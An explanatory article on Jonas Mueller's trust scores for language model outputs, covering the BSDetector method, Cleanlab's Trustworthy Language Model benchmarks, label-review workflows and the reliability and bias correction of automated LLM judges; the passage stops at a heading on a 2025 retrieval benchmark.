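# Jonas Mueller on trust scores for language model data extraction and automated judging

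## The problem of unmarked errors and the 2023 scoring method

A trust score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to a language model's output, and it should be lower when the output is more likely to be wrong. Jonas Mueller, a machine learning researcher, has worked on such scores since 2023. They are mainly used when an organization runs a model over thousands of documents to label them, extract names and amounts, or grade text that another model wrote. People cannot check all of that output, and Mueller argues that they can use the scores to decide which parts to check.

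Mueller holds a doctorate in machine learning from MIT and led research at Amazon Web Services on AutoML, the automatic selection and tuning of machine learning models, according to his NVIDIA author biography, *Jonas Mueller*. In 2021 he and two other MIT PhDs founded Cleanlab, a San Francisco company whose software looks for errors in data and in model outputs, and he served as its chief scientist. Handshake, a career network that also supplies expert labor to AI laboratories, acquired Cleanlab in January 2026, as Cleanlab's chief executive, Curtis Northcutt, announced in *Letter from the CEO* (2026). Cleanlab sold trust scores from 2024 in a product called the Trustworthy Language Model, and its own staff ran most of the tests of how well the scores work. Because the company had a financial interest in the results, the tables deserve a closer reading than the abstracts.

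### Finding the wrong answers in a pile

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 10,000 customer emails by subject, and the model gets 95 percent of them right. The other 500 labels are wrong, but a wrong "billing" label looks the same as a correct one. Staff have time to read 500 emails. If they pick at random, they will find about 25 of the errors. If a score ranks most of the wrong labels lowest, and staff read the 500 lowest-scoring emails, they will find far more.

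The simplest way to get a trust score is to send a self-evaluation prompt, a further request in which the model rates its own answer, for example from 0 to 100. This is a special case of LLM-as-judge, in which a language model grades its own or another model's output. Another method uses token probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each candidate token a probability before choosing one. The token log-probability score averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It takes almost no extra computation, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities. The score also partly measures how predictable the wording was, so a correct answer in an unusual phrasing can score badly.

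Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose three correct outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A reviewer with time to check only the two lowest-scoring outputs would catch the error at 0.3 but miss the one at 0.7, because the other check would go to the correct output at 0.6.

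AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83, even though the highest score is then only 0.09. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the outputs scored 0.8 are correct. A good ranking is enough to pick out the 500 emails with the lowest scores for review, but someone who wants to accept everything above 0.9 unread and know how many errors to expect also needs calibration.

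### How BSDetector computes its score

Chen and Mueller (2023) proposed BSDetector in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*. Jiuhai Chen was then at Cleanlab and the University of Maryland. The method needs no token probabilities or extra training, and it works with any model that users can access only through text input and output. It combines two signals: whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, and whether it confirms that answer when questioned.

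For the first signal, BSDetector asks the model the same question five more times. The original answer uses a temperature setting of 0, which makes the output as close to fixed as possible, while the five samples use 1.0, which lets it vary. BSDetector also asks for a step-by-step explanation before the answer in each sample, but leaves the user's original prompt unchanged.

BSDetector then compares each sample with the original answer in two ways. A small separate classifier estimates the probability that the two texts contradict each other. It reads the pair in both orders, and one minus the average probability gives a value s. The other value, r, is 1 if the two answers match exactly and 0 if they do not. Chen and Mueller added r because such classifiers, which learn from pairs of sentences, can be unreliable on one-word answers. The similarity for each sample is

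o = 0.8s + 0.2r

and the average of the five similarities is the observed consistency, O.

The second signal comes from two follow-up questions. The first shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct, incorrect, or whether the model is not sure. The second asks whether it is really sure and has it choose again. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and the average is S. Chen and Mueller chose multiple choice because a request for a rating from 0 to 100 nearly always drew a number above 90, which is useless for ranking. The final score is

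C = 0.7O + 0.3S

The paper explains this last formula incorrectly, so it is better to follow the formula itself. The paper recommends a larger weight the more one trusts the model's self-assessment, but that weight, 0.7, multiplies the consistency term, so raising it reduces the influence of self-assessment.

Suppose the original answer to a question about Australia's capital is "Canberra". Four of five samples agree, each with s = 0.95 and r = 1, so each has a similarity of 0.96. The fifth answers "Sydney", with s = 0.05 and r = 0, for a similarity of 0.04. The average is O = 0.776. The model is then asked twice about its answer and picks "correct" and then "not sure", so S = 0.75. The score is 0.7 × 0.776 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.77. Answering and scoring the question takes eight calls to the model, compared with one for the answer alone.

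The two signals can catch different mistakes. A model may give the same wrong answer every time it gets a certain kind of question, in which case consistency is high and only the follow-up questions can expose the error. Or it may rate any answer it is shown as correct, while the variation among its samples reveals that it was guessing. The score gives more weight to consistency. If all five samples match a wrong answer exactly and the model then rates that answer as wrong twice, the score is still about 0.7. If the samples all contradict the answer and the model rates it as correct twice, the score is about 0.3. Neither signal catches an error that the model repeats in all five samples and rates as correct both times. The score is then near 1, because all the evidence except the small classifier's comparison comes from the model being scored.

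### The 2023 results

Chen and Mueller tested the method on four question-answering benchmarks. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school mathematics problems, CSQA tests common sense with multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The models are long obsolete, and the figures are of historical interest. The table gives AUROC for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, including results for two variants of the method in which Chen and Mueller changed one component.

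| Benchmark | Follow-up questions alone | BSDetector | BSDetector, samples without explanations | BSDetector, word overlap as similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.831 | 0.951 | 0.837 | 0.896 |
| CSQA | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.665 | 0.857 |
| SVAMP | 0.839 | 0.927 | 0.882 | 0.917 |
| TriviaQA | 0.655 | 0.817 | 0.792 | 0.650 |

The combined score beat the follow-up questions alone on every benchmark, and on CSQA those questions did no better than guessing. Token log-probabilities were available only for an older model, Text-Davinci-003. On that model, they scored between 0.490 and 0.708, while BSDetector scored between 0.743 and 0.936.

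Much of the advantage in mathematics comes from the explanations. Without them, the GSM8K figure falls from 0.951 to 0.837, barely above the figure for the follow-up questions alone. The model gives the original answer quickly but works through the problem before giving each sample, so on arithmetic BSDetector is partly checking a weaker answer against better ones. This would also explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47 to 69 percent when Chen and Mueller generated five candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score, which took about ten times the computation. On CSQA, the same method raised accuracy by half a percentage point.

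Chen and Mueller call their similarity measure essential, but their table contradicts this for CSQA. Plain word overlap, the share of words that two answers have in common, scored 0.857 there, compared with 0.769 for BSDetector. Similarity between numerical representations of the answers (embeddings) scored 0.849. CSQA answers are short picks from a list, and the contradiction classifier, which carries 80 percent of the weight, is unreliable on such text. On TriviaQA, where the same fact can be worded in many ways, BSDetector does better and word overlap drops to 0.650. The measure helps with free-form answers, but a simpler comparison would have worked better for choices from a fixed list, which make up most labeling.

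Doubling the number of samples to ten improved results by only about 0.01 on the two mathematics sets and 0.033 on CSQA, and slightly worsened them on TriviaQA. The paper also applied the scores to GPT-4's verdicts as a judge.

### An independent comparison in 2026

All of those figures come from the method's inventors. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026), from a group at Nanjing University, compared 21 methods of scoring confidence, including BSDetector. It used TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Four of the five models were small, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Two came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Meta's Llama 3.2 family. The small models answered directly in one setting and reasoned in writing first in another. The fifth model, the much larger DeepSeek-V3, only answered directly.

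Three of the study's seven measures, including AUROC, assess ranking, and higher scores are better. Another three assess calibration, and one assesses the trade-off between errors and the share of answers kept. For those four, lower scores are better. The next table shows AUROC for BSDetector and then for Deg, a method that looks only at how much sampled answers agree with one another and shared the best overall rank.

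| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning | TriviaQA, direct | TriviaQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.44 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.67 | 0.45 / 0.81 | 0.54 / 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.68 | not tested | 0.58 / 0.57 | not tested |

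When the four small models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, BSDetector had the highest AUROC of any method for all four, which fits its strong GSM8K result in 2023. It also ranked first among the seven methods tested on DeepSeek-V3 for mathematics. When the small models had to answer GSM8K directly, it did worse than guessing for three of the four, so a user who reviewed those models' lowest-scored answers first would, on average, have found errors more slowly than by checking in random order. These direct-answer results are weak evidence about everyday use, because the models got roughly 97 percent of the problems wrong and an AUROC based on so few correct answers could easily change.

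Trivia is the bigger problem for the method. On the two Llama models, BSDetector was near chance, while Deg stayed above 0.8. Small models judge their own answers poorly, and P(True), a more direct self-evaluation method, was also near chance on the Llama models' direct answers. But self-assessment makes up only 30 percent of the BSDetector formula, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Part of the gap probably comes from how BSDetector draws or compares its samples. On HumanEval, its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 with no clear pattern.

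Ou and colleagues place BSDetector in the third tier for direct answers, based on an average over all seven measures. That average combines ranking with calibration, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B answering directly, BSDetector had the best AUROC of the 16 methods tested, but its scores differed from the observed accuracy by 57 percentage points on average. The scores would have worked for choosing which answers to review but been badly misleading as probabilities.

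Ou and colleagues also report that BSDetector and the two self-evaluation methods give steadier results across tasks, and suggest that the extra judgment step makes scores more robust. The AUROC figures for BSDetector do little to support this. With Qwen3-1.7B answering directly, its AUROC ranges from 0.35 on mathematics to 0.72 on trivia, a wider spread than Deg's. With the smaller Llama model, its AUROC is steady but close to chance, between 0.44 and 0.53.

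## Labels and extracted values: trust scores against self-evaluation prompts, 2024

The Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which Cleanlab launched in April 2024, is a commercial product that uses BSDetector's two signals. A customer picks a base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and TLM returns that model's answer with a trust score. TLM can also score existing answers, including those people wrote, so a team can run it on old labels as well as new ones.

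Cleanlab described the components of the score but not their weights. Athalye, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model*, write that TLM calls the base model several times to reflect on candidate answers, to compute "probabilistic measures" and to check whether the candidates agree in meaning. Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model*, an early reference page for programmers, lists a default of eight samples plus self-reflection, whereas BSDetector drew five samples. The settings that use more computation also generate four or six candidate answers and return the one with the highest score, much as Chen and Mueller had done with five. In a later version of the reference, Cleanlab added a separate setting for classification and let users replace the contradiction test with plain word overlap. This option makes sense for labels because word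 overlap had outperformed the contradiction classifier on the multiple-choice questions in the 2023 paper.

MIT Technology Review's report on the launch, *Chatbot answers are all made up*, says that TLM sent each query to five versions of DBRX, an open model from Databricks, reworded the query with synonyms, and had the models comment on one another's answers. Cleanlab's main benchmarks do not test this broader design, because they used a single base model to both write and score the answers.

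### Accepting some labels and reviewing the rest

In the workflow that Cleanlab proposed, a team sets a threshold for the trust score, accepts every label that scores above it and sends the others to people. In the launch post, Athalye and colleagues ask a model which compliance issue a document raises: HIPAA (the US health privacy law), FERPA (the US law on student records), GDPR (the EU data protection law) or none. The model gives the label HIPAA to a document about storing patients' data on unencrypted public servers, and the label scores 0.984. It wrongly gives the label FERPA to a notice about website cookies, and that label scores 0.426.

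Their extraction example takes operating voltages from the datasheets of electronic parts. A range of 1.8 to 5.5 volts for one chip scores 0.937, and a range of 1 to 15 volts for another part scores 0.567. These four cases illustrate the claim but do not measure how well it holds, because any informative score would produce a few pairs like these. The tutorial behind the example, Cleanlab's *Information Extraction from Documents using the Trustworthy Language Model*, does explain one of the errors. A datasheet listed several product models with different input ranges, and the language model merged them into a single range of 3.3 to 280 volts, which scored 0.489.

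Zhang and Mueller (2024), in *OpenAI's o1 surpassed using the Trustworthy Language Model*, counted errors on a small extraction task. OpenAI's o1-preview had to find the first name in each of 98 texts, and it got 90 right. Of the 78 answers with the highest trust scores, 75 were right. The 20 lowest-scoring answers therefore contained five of the eight errors, while a random 20 would contain one or two on average. Eight errors are very few to judge by, and Zhang and Mueller did not run a self-evaluation prompt on the same texts.

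The figures used to sell TLM are harder to assess. Northcutt told MIT Technology Review that TLM cut the workload by about 80 percent when Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy, searched tens of thousands of corporate documents for health-care compliance problems. At a large bank, it more than halved the number of documents people had to check. Neither figure comes with a count of the mistakes left in unread documents, and without one a smaller workload means little, because a team can always save work by checking less.

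Cleanlab's *Data Annotation/Labeling with TLM*, an undated tutorial, opens by suggesting that the model label 99 percent of cases and people label the remaining 1 percent. Judging by the tutorial's own data, people would need to label a much larger share. The model sorted messages from bank customers into eleven categories with 83.7 percent accuracy. Even if the 1 percent sent to people were all errors, accuracy on the rest would reach only 84.5 percent. To get above 90 percent, Cleanlab had to set aside about 20 percent of the messages, those that scored 0.8 or lower. That is still worthwhile, because staff would find roughly half of the errors by reading a fifth of the messages.

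The 0.8 threshold does not carry over to other tasks. Cleanlab's *Quickstart*, written for a later version of the software, warns that the general level of the scores may differ between applications and advises users to choose a threshold for each. To choose well, a team needs some labels it has already checked. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers a more formal way to decide which labels to send to people, one that controls the error rate without needing calibrated scores. Its test tasks include sorting news articles by political leaning and texts by their stance on climate change, with the model's own stated probability as the score.

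### The 2024 benchmarks

Cleanlab compared TLM with the token log-probability score and a self-evaluation prompt on five datasets. Three of them, TriviaQA, SVAMP and GSM8K, were also in the 2023 paper. The fourth, ARC, contains grade-school multiple-choice questions. The fifth, Diagnosis, is the closest to a labeling job because the model reads a patient's description of symptoms and picks one of 22 conditions. In one example, a patient reports a severe headache, a mild fever and small red spots on the back. The model answered migraine when the right answer was dengue, and TLM gave the model's answer a trust score of 0.221.

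Cleanlab's benchmark is stronger because every question has one known answer, which let the company grade answers by matching instead of using another model to judge them. It also helps that all three methods scored answers from the same base model and used that model to do the scoring.

Goh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) print the full self-evaluation prompt in *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude*. Given the question and the answer, the model writes a short explanation, then rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is that the answer is "good and accurate". A 1 means the answer may be entirely off-topic, a 3 means moderate confidence with room for improvement, and a 5 means extreme confidence that the answer is highly accurate. Cleanlab labels this method Self-Eval in its tables.

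The prompt is reasonable but has weaknesses as a test of labels. Its scale mixes relevance with accuracy, and every disease on the list is relevant, even when it is the wrong answer. With only five grades, many answers also tie, and a reviewer cannot tell which of them to read first. Goh and colleagues report that other wordings, and scales of 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, gave worse results.

The table gives AUROC for GPT-4, from the April post, and for GPT-4o, from September.

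| Dataset | GPT-4, log-probability | GPT-4, Self-Eval | GPT-4, TLM | GPT-4o, log-probability | GPT-4o, Self-Eval | GPT-4o, TLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.704 | 0.623 | 0.812 | 0.640 | 0.574 | 0.817 |
| ARC | 0.755 | 0.659 | 0.861 | 0.815 | 0.686 | 0.850 |
| SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.793 | 0.973 | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.788 |
| GSM8K | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.994 | 0.424 | 0.504 | 0.659 |
| Diagnosis | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.596 | 0.722 |

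TLM beat Self-Eval on every dataset with both models, often by a wide margin. Its lead over log-probabilities was less consistent, and on Diagnosis with GPT-4o, log-probabilities scored slightly higher (0.730 to 0.722).

That result contradicts the conclusion of Goh and colleagues, who write that TLM detects bad answers better than both rivals "across all datasets and LLM models". However, a difference of 0.008 in AUROC is too small to establish that log-probabilities are better on Diagnosis. Goh and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and for each model they reported a second measure, accuracy on the 80 percent of answers with the highest scores. On GSM8K with GPT-4o mini, Self-Eval reached 84.2 percent on this measure and TLM 82.1 percent, although TLM had the better AUROC. This result and the one on Diagnosis are the only two exceptions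 to TLM's lead in the post's 50 head-to-head comparisons.

### What the scores do for 100 diagnoses

A team cannot work out from AUROC alone how many errors it will find. It also needs the model's accuracy before review, which *TLM Lite* (Goh, 2024) reports as 68.9 percent for GPT-4o on Diagnosis. At that rate, about 31 labels in a batch of 100 are wrong. If staff check the 20 labels with the lowest TLM scores, accuracy on the other 80 is 75.8 percent. About 19 errors remain among those 80, so staff have found the other 12.

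| How staff choose 20 of 100 labels | Accuracy of the other 80 | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% | 6 | 25 |
| Lowest Self-Eval ratings | 73.6% | 10 | 21 |
| Lowest log-probability scores | 74.8% | 11 | 20 |
| Lowest TLM scores | 75.8% | 12 | 19 |
| A perfect ranking | 86.1% | 20 | 11 |

TLM finds twice as many errors as random checking for the same amount of reading. It finds about two more errors than Self-Eval and one more than log-probabilities, which need no further calls to the model. All three methods fall well short of a perfect ranking, and after the TLM review almost a quarter of the unread labels are still wrong. That error rate is too high to accept those labels unread if a wrong diagnosis matters.

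TLM also scores higher than Self-Eval on Diagnosis with the other models. Across GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, TLM's AUROC ranges from 0.679 to 0.722, while Self-Eval's ranges from 0.538 to 0.654.

### Cost, and cheaper models as scorers

At its default setting, TLM draws eight samples and asks the model to reflect, while Self-Eval makes one request. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and recommend TLM for higher-stakes work. The 2024 posts report no comparison using equal computation, so they do not show whether TLM's method is better or whether it just uses more calls. A fair test would give Self-Eval the same amount of computation, for example by averaging nine ratings of the same answer.

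If the benchmark used the default setting, a team with 100 diagnoses would pay for at least 800 additional calls to find about two more errors than Self-Eval does. That can still be worth the money, because calls to a small model are cheap and a missed error in a medical or legal file may cost far more than 400 such calls. For sorting customer emails, the log-probability score looks like the better place to start, if the model's supplier reveals the probabilities.

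Cleanlab addressed the cost problem with TLM Lite, in which one model writes the answers and a cheaper one, the verifier model, scores them. Goh used GPT-4o to write the answers and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. TLM Lite's AUROC was lower than the full version's on four datasets, for example 0.746 against 0.817 on TriviaQA, and slightly higher on SVAMP. TLM Lite beat Self-Eval on all five datasets when GPT-4o mini also did the self-evaluation.

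TLM Lite was again weak on Diagnosis. On the 80 percent of labels with the highest scores, it tied with the GPT-4o mini version of Self-Eval at 72.8 percent. In the other September post, a single rating by GPT-4o had reached 73.6 percent, and GPT-4o's log-probabilities had reached 74.8 percent. Log-probabilities also beat TLM Lite on both measures on ARC. A customer with access to them would have gained nothing from TLM Lite on the two datasets where the model picks from a fixed list.

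### Does TLM measure the model's ignorance?

Athalye and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for TLM's lead. They argue that Self-Eval and log-probabilities capture only aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the question, while TLM also captures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In diagnosis, for example, symptoms that fit two diseases equally well create aleatoric uncertainty, and a disease that hardly appeared in the training data creates epistemic uncertainty.

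The benchmarks cannot support this division, because they count errors without sorting them by cause. The division is also doubtful because self-evaluation can detect ignorance, as when a model gives its answer a low rating because it does not recognize the disease. Sampling draws answers from the same probabilities that the log-probability score summarizes, so it misses errors that the model repeats, as it does in BSDetector.

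Cleanlab's material is inconsistent about which kind of uncertainty vague prompts involve. The launch post gives a vague request as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the reference page links vague prompts to epistemic uncertainty and says that sampling measures it. In the test of first names, one text began with "Tavares", which could be a first name or a surname, and the answer scored 0.665. Zhang and Mueller rightly present this as a success, but the score fell because the question was ambiguous.

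MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident LLMs* reports that MIT researchers have raised the same objection to repeated prompts. The five-model design that MIT Technology Review described might have helped here, since one model may contain information that another lacks. The benchmarks did not include this evidence.

A weaker version of Cleanlab's argument is better supported. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that differences in meaning between samples can reveal errors that token probabilities don't, and that token probabilities are sometimes informative when the samples all agree. Combining imperfect signals is an adequate explanation for TLM's results.

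### Newer tests of self-evaluation

The models in these benchmarks are long out of date, and the newer independent tests cover TLM's components but not TLM itself. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), of the US health company CVS Health, adapted Chen and Mueller's follow-up question and compared it with sampling and token-probability scores on six question-answering sets. On SVAMP with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the best sampling score had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.51 for the follow-up question. Sampling and token probabilities generally did better on the other sets too. These results support Cleanlab's low opinion of self-evaluation, but Bouchard and Chauhan also used old models, generated 15 extra answers per question for the sampling scores, and did not test extraction.

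Results with newer models are less favorable to sampling. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026) compared the signals on 50 difficult science questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement between samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, 0.31 against 0.21 for the model's self-ratings, but the self-ratings gave the better trade-off between errors and the share of questions answered. With so few questions, either result could be chance.

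The most relevant test for labeling comes from *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026). Its four datasets cover the sentiment of film reviews (two sets), the topics of questions, and the match between products and shop searches. Each model gave a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its label, and this was compared with agreement among four sampled labels. Stated confidence takes less compute and was clearly better on these labels, with an average AUROC of 0.661 against 0.573 for Qwen3-32B and 0.691 against 0.579 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. TLM draws more samples and adds reflection, so this result does not refute TLM, but it is a reason not to assume that success on trivia and arithmetic carries over to labels.

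Merdjanovska and colleagues also report a comparison close to the equal-cost test that Cleanlab did not run. Averaging four stated confidences cost about four times as much as asking once and raised AUROC only to 0.678 for Qwen and 0.705 for Claude. Asking once for the two most likely labels, each with a confidence, cost much less than averaging and did slightly better, at 0.689 and 0.710.

Ties remain a problem for stated confidence. On one set of film reviews, Qwen used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95 percent. A team that wanted at least 98 percent accuracy on the labels it kept had to set aside 39.7 percent of all labels, because the next available threshold, which set aside 23.6 percent, gave slightly less than 98 percent accuracy. Ties also affect Cleanlab's figures for the top 80 percent, because with only five possible ratings,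 the cut can easily fall inside a group of tied answers. The accuracy then depends on which of those answers happen to be included.

Merdjanovska and colleagues break the ties by using the probabilities the model assigns to each digit. Suppose the model writes 95. For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the second, it gave 5 a probability of 0.9 and 0 a probability of 0.1. The expected digits are 8.8 and 4.5, so the confidence is 88 + 4.5, or 92.5. On the film reviews, this reduced the share of labels the team had to set aside, from 39.7 to 28.1 percent, without any extra calls to the model. The method requires token probabilities, which the team could not get for Claude.

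## Automated judges: scoring their verdicts and competing with them, 2023 to 2025

Developers who test chatbots often have a language model grade the answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A team can use trust scores to find the judge's doubtful verdicts and have people re-grade them, much as it would check doubtful labels. It can also skip the judge and use the original answer's trust score as the grade. Mueller's 2023 paper tested trust scores on verdicts, while Cleanlab's later benchmarks, including those against Self-Eval in 2024, compared trust scores with automated judges.

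### How often GPT-4's verdicts were wrong

Chen and Mueller had Text-Davinci-003 answer TriviaQA questions, then gave GPT-4 each question and answer and asked whether the answer was correct. GPT-4 had no answer key and relied on its own knowledge, and its verdicts were right 83.67 percent of the time. For comparison, a judge that approved every answer would have been right about 70 percent of the time, because Text-Davinci-003 answered 69.8 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly elsewhere in the paper.

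GPT-4 also rated summaries from Summarize-from-feedback, a dataset that includes human ratings of each summary's quality. It graded each summary bad, fair, good or excellent, and Chen and Mueller converted these grades to a scale of 1 to 4. The mean squared error against the human ratings was 0.707, about the same as if GPT-4 had been one grade off on seven summaries in ten and exactly right on the rest. Some of that error may arise because people don't always agree on a summary's grade.

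Chen and Mueller scored verdicts by applying BSDetector to the grading request itself. A high score therefore means the verdict is probably right, even if the verdict is that the answer is wrong.

### Re-grading the doubtful verdicts

In the human-review experiment, Chen and Mueller had people grade the answers whose verdicts had the lowest scores and kept GPT-4's verdicts for the rest. For comparison, they also had people grade the same number of answers picked at random. Choosing by score gave more accurate results on both datasets.

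Chen and Mueller plot this advantage without stating its size, but the judge's accuracy limits how large it can be. About 82 of 500 TriviaQA verdicts would be wrong. If people re-graded 100 verdicts at random, they would correct about 16 errors and raise accuracy to 87 percent. If the trust scores ranked the verdicts perfectly, re-grading the 100 least trusted would catch all 82.

### Dropping the doubtful verdicts

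Chen and Mueller also tried a version that needs no human labor. They took 500 answers, removed the 20 percent whose verdicts had the lowest scores, and averaged GPT-4's grades over the remaining 400. They repeated this 500 times and compared the results with the average over all 500 answers and the average after removing a random 20 percent. They write that on TriviaQA the average "consistently reaches an accuracy of 1.0", which they take to indicate "completely trustworthy LLM-based evaluations".

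That conclusion is too strong, and it is unclear what the 1.0 measures. If it is the share of the remaining verdicts that were right, the 100 dropped verdicts must have included nearly all of the roughly 82 wrong ones. The scores would then need an AUROC of at least 0.957, but BSDetector's best result on TriviaQA answers in the same paper was 0.828. GPT-4 may well have been better at identifying its wrong verdicts than older models were at identifying their wrong answers, but the paper gives no AUROC for the verdicts.

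The paper's text describes a different target, the average human grade over all the answers. A judge can come close to that average while getting many verdicts wrong. Suppose 350 of 500 answers are right, and the judge wrongly rejects 35 of those and wrongly accepts 45 of the other 150. It makes 80 mistakes, about as many as GPT-4 would have made, but it accepts 360 answers, so the estimated accuracy is 72 percent when the true figure is 70.

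Now suppose the team drops the 100 most doubtful verdicts, and 70 of those were on wrong answers. Of the 400 answers left, 320 are right, so the judge reports 80 percent even if it makes no mistakes on them. That average is ten points off the true figure for all 500 answers, compared with two points off before the verdicts were dropped.

The bias will probably tend to make the model under test look better than it is, because a judge is more likely to be unsure about obscure questions, and the model is more likely to have answered those wrong.

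The summaries provide better evidence for dropping verdicts. GPT-4's average score for them moved closer to the human average than it did with all verdicts kept or with a random fifth removed. Chen and Mueller say they compared it with the human average for the full set, so the result already includes any selection bias. It may still depend on whether GPT-4 graded too harshly or too generously. If it graded too harshly, for example, removing a batch of poor summaries would raise its average toward the human one even if its verdicts on those summaries were no less accurate than the rest.

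Human review of the same cases avoids the problem because every answer stays in the average. In the example, people grade the 100 doubtful answers and find 30 right. Adding the 320 that the judge correctly approved gives 350 right answers out of 500, or 70 percent.

### Estimating accuracy without the bias

Real judges also make confident mistakes, and a team that reviews only the lowest-scoring verdicts will not learn how many there are. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, recommend sorting outputs into groups by confidence, checking a random sample from each group, and weighting each group's accuracy by its size. In the example above, a team might check 40 of the 400 confident cases and 10 of the 100 doubtful ones. If 32 of the confident cases and 3 of the doubtful ones are right, the estimated overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or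 70 percent. The confidence scores do not have to be calibrated, because they only determine the groups.

Choi and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which answered 80.54 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when each group's sample was proportional to its size, and 4.56 points when every group supplied the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points. Using the model's stated confidence therefore reduced the error slightly with proportional samples but increased it with equal ones.

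A team can also keep all the judge's verdicts and correct the average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical screening. Let p be the share of answers the judge approves, q₁ the share of right answers it approves, and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. The corrected accuracy is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The judge in the example has p = 0.72, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, so the formula gives 0.42 / 0.60, or 70 percent. With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true accuracy is below 75 percent and too low when it is above.

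But people have to grade a sample of answers to estimate q₀ and q₁. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 graded answers to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. With that much grading, a team may be better off without the judge. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of an answering model with a judge on MMLU-Pro, and the corrected judge would need fewer human labels than a direct check of random answers in only six of them. On a benchmark that adds images, the corrected judge would not need fewer labels in any pairing. When most answers are right, a judge can look accurate by approving nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84 percent accuracy, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023, yet correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly.

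Comparing two models through a judge is harder still, because the judge's error rates may differ between them, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Dropping doubtful verdicts could distort the comparison further if it removes more of one model's answers than the other's.

Chen and Mueller's idea of trusting a judge selectively has held up better than their claim about averages. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) uses a judge's confidence to decide when to accept its preference between two answers, and offers a statistical guarantee of agreement with people. The guarantee covers the verdicts the method accepts, so an average over those verdicts alone could still be biased.

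### A rival that contains a judge

Cleanlab presents TLM as an alternative to LLM-as-judge, but the follow-up questions in BSDetector, Mueller's 2023 method, are themselves a judge prompt. CVS Health's uqlm, a Python library for scoring model outputs, uses the same choice of correct, incorrect or not sure in its default judge template, and its guide, *LLM-as-a-Judge*, credits Chen and Mueller. The library also includes all of BSDetector. According to CVS Health's *BS Detector* page, users get this method by default when they request a combined score without choosing its components.

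This is good evidence that people outside Cleanlab found the method useful, though it doesn't show that the method is accurate. The guide's demonstration gives reason for caution about judges in general. GPT-4o answered 200 GSM8K problems without showing its work, and three models then rated each answer from 0 to 1. CVS Health chose a cutoff for each judge on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. The best cutoffs were 0.99, 0.5 and 0.03, so the same rating meant very different things from different judges. In the test, the judges scored between 0.645 and 0.679 on F1, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of right answers accepted. Accepting every answer would have scored about 0.675.

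### The 2025 retrieval benchmark

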